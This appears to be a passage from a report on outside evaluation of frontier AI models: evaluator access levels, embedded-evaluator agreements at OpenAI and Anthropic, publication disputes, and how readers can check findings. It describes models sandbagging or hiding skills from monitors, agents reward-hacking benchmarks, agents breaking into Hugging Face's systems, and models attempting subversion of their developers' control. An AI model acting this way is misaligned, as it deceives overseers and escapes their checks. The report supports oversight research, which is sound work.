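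Checkpoints are versions of a model that the developer saves during training. By comparing them with the finished model, an evaluator can see drops in performance that the final score alone would not reveal. If a checkpoint from March exploits 45 programs and the finished model exploits 20, the developer may have taught the model to refuse, or the model may have learned to hide its skill.

Apollo Research (2026) describes reading reasoning traces as a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness, but developers grant access to the traces voluntarily. An evaluator that relies on traces for one model may not have them for the next.

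Of the things evaluators need from developers, time is often the scarcest. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's full evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so a shorter test has to leave something out.

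Longer tests can delay a release. The developer may also change the model during the 20 days, leaving the evaluator with results for a version nobody will use.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to fill this gap. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it.

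**Black-box** access lets an evaluator question the model and read its output. **Grey-box** access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator train the model on their own data. **White-box** access lets the evaluator see and change everything inside the model. The table gives examples of what Charnock and colleagues list at each level of access, although a developer may grant only some of them. The last column matches these examples to the checks for sandbagging and contamination.

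| Level | Access to the model | Information | Checks it can allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning traces, checkpoints or a version without refusals | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Comparing incentives; reading traces, if the developer supplies them |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also output probabilities, a view of internal activity, and further training | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | Also probes, and training the model to recover a hidden skill |
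| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and training towards any objective the evaluator sets | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data | Also altering internal activity to see whether a skill appears, and searching the training data for test items |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. They also believe that AL1 meets the Code's "best practice" standard for appropriate access.

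This reading of the Code sets a low bar for sandbagging checks. Further training gave the clearest results in AISI's auditing game, but evaluators with only black-box access cannot do it. A developer could therefore satisfy this reading and still leave outside evaluators unable to use the method most likely to expose a hidden skill.

The label "black-box" also covers very different kinds of access. One evaluator might see only the public model's final answers, while another reads the raw reasoning of a version without refusals. A report therefore needs to describe the specific access the evaluator had, rather than only its level.

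Grey-box access can also save a lot of testing. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 320 attempts to estimate that chance to within 5 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. If the model answers without reasoning first, its output probabilities give the figure in a single attempt. This shortcut doesn't work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

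Developers may limit access because output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and because an evaluator who trains the model or studies its filters learns how to get around its protections. Charnock and colleagues respond that a developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers, offering controlled access through an interface, and giving evaluators accounts that expire. They expect these measures to work because other industries use similar ones, but they concede that setting them up takes staff time and that some of the privacy tools are still too slow for very large models.

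It is also easier for developers to give assurances about their internal results than to share them. OpenAI once gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than nothing, but an evaluator who could read those results would not have to take OpenAI's word for it.

### What OpenAI says it provides

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company gave outside evaluators of GPT-5, including early checkpoints and some internal results. Groups testing cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning directly. OpenAI says this access to the reasoning let them identify sandbagging that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

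This is generous black-box access, but the account of GPT-5 does not mention letting evaluators view the model's internal activity or train it. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators only what it intends to make public. It provides more "when the evaluations necessitate it", which OpenAI itself decides.

OpenAI did the further training itself for gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights it published. It trained the models to be as dangerous as possible and invited outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It says few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such work. This is a fair point about large training runs, but AISI's team exposed a sandbagging model by training it on one correct solution, which suggests that some useful checks need far fewer resources.

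OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a baseline for coding agents. Evaluators who study an OpenAI model can also use Codex to check their own harness. If the model scores lower in their harness than in Codex, their harness is weak.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on its members' practice leaves developers with similar control, since they choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. In early 2026, METR tried an arrangement not tied to release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Each developer then approved which parts of that information METR could disclose.

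### Five proposals for working inside the companies

By autumn, many evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. Evaluation awareness also makes test results harder to trust.

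In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them. Many people had in mind an incident that summer, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo argues that the problem arose long before a final test could have caught it.

Evaluators, researchers and OpenAI all proposed terms within five weeks. Evaluators and academics set out theirs in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, examines seven design questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on models that covertly work against their developers.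 OpenAI published its own principles, which Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* summarises, and METR made a proposal that Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Proposal | Date (2026) | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | 18 September | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk work, including private conversations | Evaluators have full editorial control; companies may make time-limited redactions on listed grounds |
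| OpenAI | September | Developer and assessor agree scope and access before testing | Assessors control their findings and disclose methods and conflicts; developers protect sensitive information |
| GovAI | 21 September | Employee-like and continuous, covering at least monitoring of internal agents, their permissions, and model alignment | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Apollo Research | 30 September | Enough to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims | Public reports |
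| METR | 14 October | Private interviews with staff | Timely, and open about limits on access and redactions |

The biggest difference is over scope, which OpenAI wants both sides to agree on before testing starts. This protects secrets and lets evaluators plan, but an evaluator who finds something odd in a training log may then need permission to investigate it. With the access that the Forum's signatories want, the evaluator could open the next file or ask the engineer who wrote it.

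Apollo Research's approach lies between these. The developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This gives evaluators a clear question, but they can miss a danger that no claim covers. To reduce this problem, Apollo also proposes claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that Apollo thinks every developer should be able to make: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models never attempted it in internal use, and reasoning about it would be noticed. Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

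The proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad finding. GovAI's researchers want a clear way to escalate it, and the Forum's signatories want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A published warning may come too late to stop a training run already under way.

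Even the Forum's signatories accept redactions to protect intellectual property, security, privacy, customers' data and public safety. They therefore agree with the companies that some facts must stay secret, but it is harder to settle who decides which facts those are.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that the companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. However, one person said that Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

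According to these people, the companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring embedded staff from working at another company at the same time. The second precaution would be harmful in a field with few experts, because someone who has seen two companies' monitoring systems is well placed to notice what one of them lacks.

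Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

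OpenAI's answer would be a real change from its earlier contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from agreements on pre-release testing. The excerpts require evaluators to submit research for "review and approval in writing" before they publish it. They also define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to.

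One of the excerpts allows researchers to publish results from a model version that OpenAI has released publicly. Unless OpenAI approves publication, results from an unreleased checkpoint remain confidential for two years, or longer if they contain a trade secret. An evaluator who found sandbagging in an early checkpoint might therefore have to reproduce it in the public model before publishing, and later training or added safeguards could hide it there.

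If developers can block reports, readers may be misled even when every published report is accurate. Suppose three of ten assessments find a serious problem, and the developer blocks two of those three reports. The public then sees one serious problem in eight reports, a rate of 12.5 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. If evaluators are allowed to announce that the developer blocked a report, readers at least know that two results are missing.

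Even without a veto, the need for future access can have a similar effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and the research group Redwood investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report.

The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. They said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence of the pressure because it comes from the evaluators themselves,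 though it does not show that they left out anything important.

### Anthropic's terms for METR and Faculty

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture remain off limits.

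The last exclusion could matter for sandbagging checks. An evaluator who relies on a model's written reasoning needs to know how much the model can reason without writing it down, which may depend partly on its architecture.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

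Only METR has these terms. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it currently lacks the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Infobae reports that Anthropic named this freedom as one of four conditions for an evaluator of frontier models, along with expertise, independence, and sufficient access. The arrangement therefore conflicts with Anthropic's own standard, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

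Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced. Its planned work includes model evaluations, attacks on safeguards, and tests of whether models behave as intended. When Reuters reported on the negotiations in October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic has since said that its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

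Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. A bank, however, cannot choose its regulator or negotiate the regulator's right to publish, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

The team's small size is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell offers no evidence specific to Anthropic, but a small team does have to choose what to leave unread, and its reports will be more useful if it discloses those choices.

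### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said that, depending on what each assessment needs, they would have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do.

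| Organisation | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and assess its monitoring |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which it runs after the main training |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training |

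METR's task is well suited to the problem of evaluation awareness because METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did in training and in tests. It therefore doesn't have to rely on how a finished model behaves in a test that the model may recognise. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. It had only a preliminary agreement for the second task, assessing monitoring.

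Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The Forum's signatories would bar a developer from owning its evaluator, and a purchase would have broken that rule.

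Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, or roughly 4,000 hours if they all work full time. The team in AISI's auditing game had 240 hours for five models, but Apollo has to cover training, testing and internal use at a whole company.

Apollo will investigate the four claims it set out in October. None is explicitly about sandbagging, but a model that hid a skill to escape its developer's controls would arguably be attempting subversion. The claim that reasoning about subversion would be detectable is especially relevant, because a monitor could find little of GPT-6 Astra's covert sandbagging in the model's reasoning.

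UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It is an improvement on METR and Redwood's earlier pilot review at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's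 AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds its own proof, for example in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses and the logs are missing, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

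This rule is partly reasonable, because employees misremember things and a casual remark can look like an official admission in print. But it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere, such as an engineer's knowledge of a decision that nobody wrote down.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers consider the November agreements much weaker than that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators' tasks are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

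Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about the company might well keep quiet. Von Arx also points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it called for independent evaluation without saying how to conduct it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them.

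OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

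The reply explains why OpenAI might start small, but it doesn't show that the access is like an employee's. The lack of standards isn't a complete explanation either, because Anthropic faced the same lack and gave METR's researchers much freer contact with its staff a month earlier. On the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Apollo's agreement also doesn't provide the candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff that the Forum's signatories had asked for.

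### When a developer writes the rules for its own evaluators

OpenAI wrote a playbook for evaluators and principles for assessments. It also chooses who assesses its own models, offers to pay them, sets their access and redacts their reports. Each of these choices could make a result look better without anyone changing a score. For example, OpenAI could invite only evaluators whose methods its models handle well, or limit an assessment to a training run that went smoothly.

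Rumman Chowdhury, the former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Without agreed standards, a laboratory that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to renew that evaluator's access.

Payment is the most familiar form of this problem, and evaluators handle it differently. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and says the payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. METR's *How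 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens.

A fixed fee removes the incentive to reach a particular conclusion in one assessment, but the evaluator may still hope for the next contract. METR avoids that pressure but, like Apollo, depends on developers for access. METR's remarks about the Hugging Face report suggest that this dependence alone can influence how evaluators write.

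There is still a good case for developers helping to write the rules. They know the best harness for their own models, which internal records exist, and which details would help an attacker. An outsider might ask for a log the company never kept, or overlook one that would settle the question. OpenAI's playbook also contains advice that could count against the company, such as reporting how refusals and sandbagging affected a result. If developers had waited for an official standard, evaluators would probably have had no embedded access in 2026.

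This argument is stronger for technical advice than for terms of publication. A developer knows its own harness, so its advice can help an evaluator get a better measurement, and others can test that advice by trying a different harness. But knowing how a model works does not make a developer a better judge of whether the public should read an unflattering finding, and outsiders cannot check whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

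The Forum's signatories therefore want outside rules on these points, including protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report. They cite AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of outside evaluations, which some evaluators have begun to use. They also want each company to host several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has four evaluators but gave each a different task, so readers will seldom be able to compare independent answers to the same question.

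## How far a reader can check a written finding

When only one organisation has studied a question, its written report may be the only evidence a reader has. In the careful report on the hacking agent, for example, reviewers disqualified four of 24 passes as hacks, leaving a score of 20 out of 100. A reader who doubts that score can check it in five ways.

| Check | What the reader needs | What it could reveal |
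|---|---|---|
| Test the text for consistency | The report itself | Numbers that do not add up, or a claim broader than the test |
| Recompute the result | Item-level data: the outcome of every attempt at every task | A wrong calculation, or an average that hides large differences between tasks |
| Re-score the transcripts | The transcripts, the agent's instructions and the scoring rules | A fifth hack that the reviewers missed |
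| Repeat the evaluation | The same model, tasks, harness and budget | A score that depended on luck or on an unreported setting |
| Rely on a second party who saw the confidential evidence | That party's statement, and a reason to trust it | Whether the withheld material supports the conclusion |

### What each check involves

Any reader can check a report for consistency. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If the report concluded from 100 small programs that the agent could not break into a company's network, a reader who asked the last question would see the gap between the test and the claim. Readers can also check the arithmetic. For example, one attempt at each of 100 programs cannot produce a success rate of 20.5 per cent. These checks can reveal errors,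 but they cannot confirm that a report is true, because invented numbers can also be consistent.

A reader can't detect a hack from item-level data, but can use it to work out things that a published average doesn't show. For example, some benchmarks report pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If it always solves 80 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^5 is 80 per cent. Both agents have the same average score, but a company that needs reliable work would much prefer the second on the tasks it can do.

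A reader who has the agents' work can apply a different standard of success to the same runs. METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, using solutions by five models from a collection kept by the research group Epoch AI. It paid maintainers of the software projects to review these solutions along with the original human fixes. Kirgis and colleagues cite its finding that maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. A reader looking for hacks also needs the full transcripts and the agent's instructions to tell whether a shortcut broke a rule.

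Rerunning a benchmark can show how scores change when someone closes a loophole. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reran two coding benchmarks in a stricter harness. It removed each project's history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for approved sources of software packages. Cursor describes a growing gap between the strict scores and the standard ones. It has an interest in this result because it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But others can repeat the test because the tasks come from public projects.

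Repeating an evaluation is often impractical. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting engineers' time. McCaslin and colleagues add that even a very detailed report may not allow a repeat, because the model version, harness or tasks may be private. Chance also makes results harder to compare. If the hacking agent's true success rate is 20 per cent, two runs of 100 programs can differ by about 11 points through chance alone, so a repeat that scored 28 would not refute the first result.

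Relying on a second party takes the least work, but the reader has to trust a person instead of examining evidence. For many findings, the reader has no alternative. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He cites the recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

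### Why a complete report is not enough

OpenAI's list of reporting items and similar lists rely on the argument that a reader can check a finding if the report is complete. This argument holds only if four premises are true.

1. The report states the facts needed to judge the finding.
2. Those facts are true, and nothing important is missing.
3. The reader has evidence to test them against.
4. The evaluator's checks would have caught the threat if it had been there.

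The sentence "Reviewers read all 24 passes and disqualified four" satisfies the first premise. The second premise is false if the reviewers only skimmed half of the transcripts, the third if the evaluator keeps the transcripts private, and the fourth if the reviewers read carefully but did not recognise a subtle hack. In that last case, the report would be true but the score would still be too high.

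A reporting standard can secure only the first premise, and only if evaluators follow it. Most currently do not, since over 96 per cent of the results in Ghosh and colleagues' database lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test. McCaslin and colleagues recall companies that misled the public about safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A better reporting form would probably not have stopped either company.

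Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR could examine the reasoning for itself, but it had to trust that OpenAI answered the checklist honestly and knew enough to answer it correctly.

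A true report can also leave out something readers want. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn.

### What outsiders found in public transcripts

Publishing transcripts is the most direct way to establish the third premise. For example, in 2025 researchers reported on SWE-bench's public issue page that agents could look up fixes in the projects' stored history.

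The SWE-bench repository hosts transcripts of the entries on its leaderboard. According to CAISI, community members later reviewed them to assess how the loophole had affected the results. The original teams did not know about the loophole, so no reporting standard could have made them disclose it. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have had to rerun old models or trust each team's account of its own runs. CAISI does not say how much the scores changed, so the example is evidence that public transcripts make this check possible, but not of how serious the problem was.

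CAISI realised from reading transcripts posted by other evaluators that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they were running it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was right.

Transcripts can also contain clues about evaluation awareness. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later. A reader would have needed to see the tools' output as well as the model's own words to notice it.

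Kirgis and colleagues re-scored τ-Bench Airline more fully, using runs by 13 models on 50 tasks. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Two language models saw the transcript and the expected answer, but not the original score, and judged whether each answer deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. The expected answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in eight.

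Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The two figures imply that the models averaged only 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks:

(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. They learned only after finishing their analysis that another group had already found many of the same problems. This agreement is good evidence that the faults are real.

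The same transcripts also showed a difference between models that the benchmark's score does not measure. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, though their pass^5 scores were similar.

### What the papers on log analysis recommend

Kirgis and colleagues call this "log analysis", the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. They want developers and benchmark owners to release transcripts by default, with restricted access where necessary. They also propose common file formats, agreed redaction methods, and a public register of known faults in each benchmark. The register would especially help readers of old reports, which do not change when someone later finds a loophole in the benchmark.

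Both papers warn that a transcript means little without its context. Dubois and colleagues want analysts to know how the test scored answers, which tools and token limits the agent had, and what its prompts contained. They also recommend removing incomplete runs before analysis. Removing them is sensible, but an evaluator that publishes only the remaining runs should state how many it removed and why. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the agent often crashed or ran out of budget.

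Kirgis and colleagues advise counting a behaviour separately in passed and failed runs. If the hacking agent cheated in 15 runs but passed in only one of them, cheating raised its score by at most one point. A report that gives only the total of 15 would make the score look much less trustworthy than it is.

One objection to log analysis is that if a language model reviews the transcripts, someone has to evaluate the reviewer, and perhaps the reviewer's reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a good judge. They add that reading a few transcripts closely costs less than running more tests, and that the evaluator often learns more from it.

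This reply is convincing for behaviour that people can recognise, because they can label a sample and count the reviewer's mistakes. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the current tools are not foolproof and need evaluation themselves. They note that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had limitations and biases.

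### What publication can cost

Transcripts contain the test tasks and often the answers, so publishing them can ruin a private benchmark. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for just a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request. McCaslin and colleagues ask for just one example item with the model's response, which can help a reader judge what kind of skill the test measures but is not enough to confirm a score.

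Publishing only some of the transcripts gives readers limited protection against missed hacks. Suppose the evaluator publishes a random 20 of the hacking agent's 100 transcripts and none contains a hack. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 12 of the other 80 could still contain one. If the evaluator picks the 20 by hand, readers learn even less, because they have to trust that the choice was fair. To avoid this, an outsider could draw the sample. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of every transcript with the report, so that nobody could alter a file undetected before handing it over.

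Hazardous content is harder to deal with, because a transcript of a working exploit contains instructions for an attack, and removing the dangerous steps also removes the proof that the attack worked. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since transcripts can reveal how an unreleased model reasons. Kirgis and colleagues think that anonymisation and restricted access for independent evaluators can deal with contamination, trade secrets and privacy. Restricted access allows a real check, but only by the few people who get it, so other readers have to trust them.

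For a public benchmark such as SWE-bench, releasing transcripts by default is the right policy, because the tasks are already public and the drawbacks are small. The drawbacks are greatest for private tests of dangerous abilities, which are also the tests most likely to affect whether a developer releases a model. When evaluators cannot share transcripts, CAISI suggests that they describe their settings and how they reviewed the runs. These descriptions are useful, but readers must again trust that the evaluator's account is accurate.

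### Statements by a party who saw the evidence

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues rely on a statement by an independent body that has received them. Readers learn that someone without a stake in the result has seen the evidence, even though they can't see it themselves.

The value of such a statement depends on what the outside body did. "We received the transcripts" confirms only that the transcripts exist. "We read all 24 passes and agree that 20 are genuine" is a second opinion on the score. A statement that the institute reran ten of the tasks would be stronger still.

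METR has played this role for Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages mattered, which a reader of the public version could not do.

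Auditors differ in how much they see and how much they take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell what kind of audit they are relying on.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice; the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
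| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If this assessment is right, no auditor can currently guarantee that a developer has not deceived it, so nobody can fully establish the second premise. The levels also concern deception by the developer, but a model that sandbags could mislead both the developer and the auditor.

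Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. The score of 20, for example, might expire when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. They also call for disclosure of financial ties, and for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if auditing became standard. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, although they also know best what current audits lack.

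At a higher level the auditor sees more, but the reader still cannot check anything more and has to trust the auditor. The reader also needs to know what the auditor was free to publish.

### When the evaluator's own check is weak

Neither public transcripts nor an independent statement will establish the fourth premise if the original check was poor. An institute can truthfully confirm that an evaluator ran a sandbagging test and reported it accurately, even if the test would have missed most models that sandbag.

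An evaluator can estimate how many reward hacks its reviewers missed by testing them as AISI tested its scanner, counting how many known hacks they catch. If the reviewers catch a share *d* of hacks, the four they found suggest a true total of about 4 / *d*. A *d* of 80 per cent would mean five hacks and a corrected score of 19, while a *d* of 50 per cent would mean eight hacks and a score of 16. Four hacks are too few for a precise estimate, but readers can at least see that the score depends on the reviewers' skill. If the transcripts are public, somebody with a better method can search them again years later and correct the score further.

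Neither remedy works as well for sandbagging. Evaluators have few known cases for measuring a detection rate, and a deliberate failure may leave no evidence in the transcript. O'Brien warns that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text, and recommends minimum standards for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Apollo Research argues instead for deeper access, including to models' internals. Both proposals would improve the evaluator's check, but readers benefit only if the report states how well that check works.

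### The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI

METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review in October 2026, but the public saw very little of the extensive material they examined. CNA reports that one researcher from each group examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked on devices that OpenAI issued and kept on its premises.

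OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

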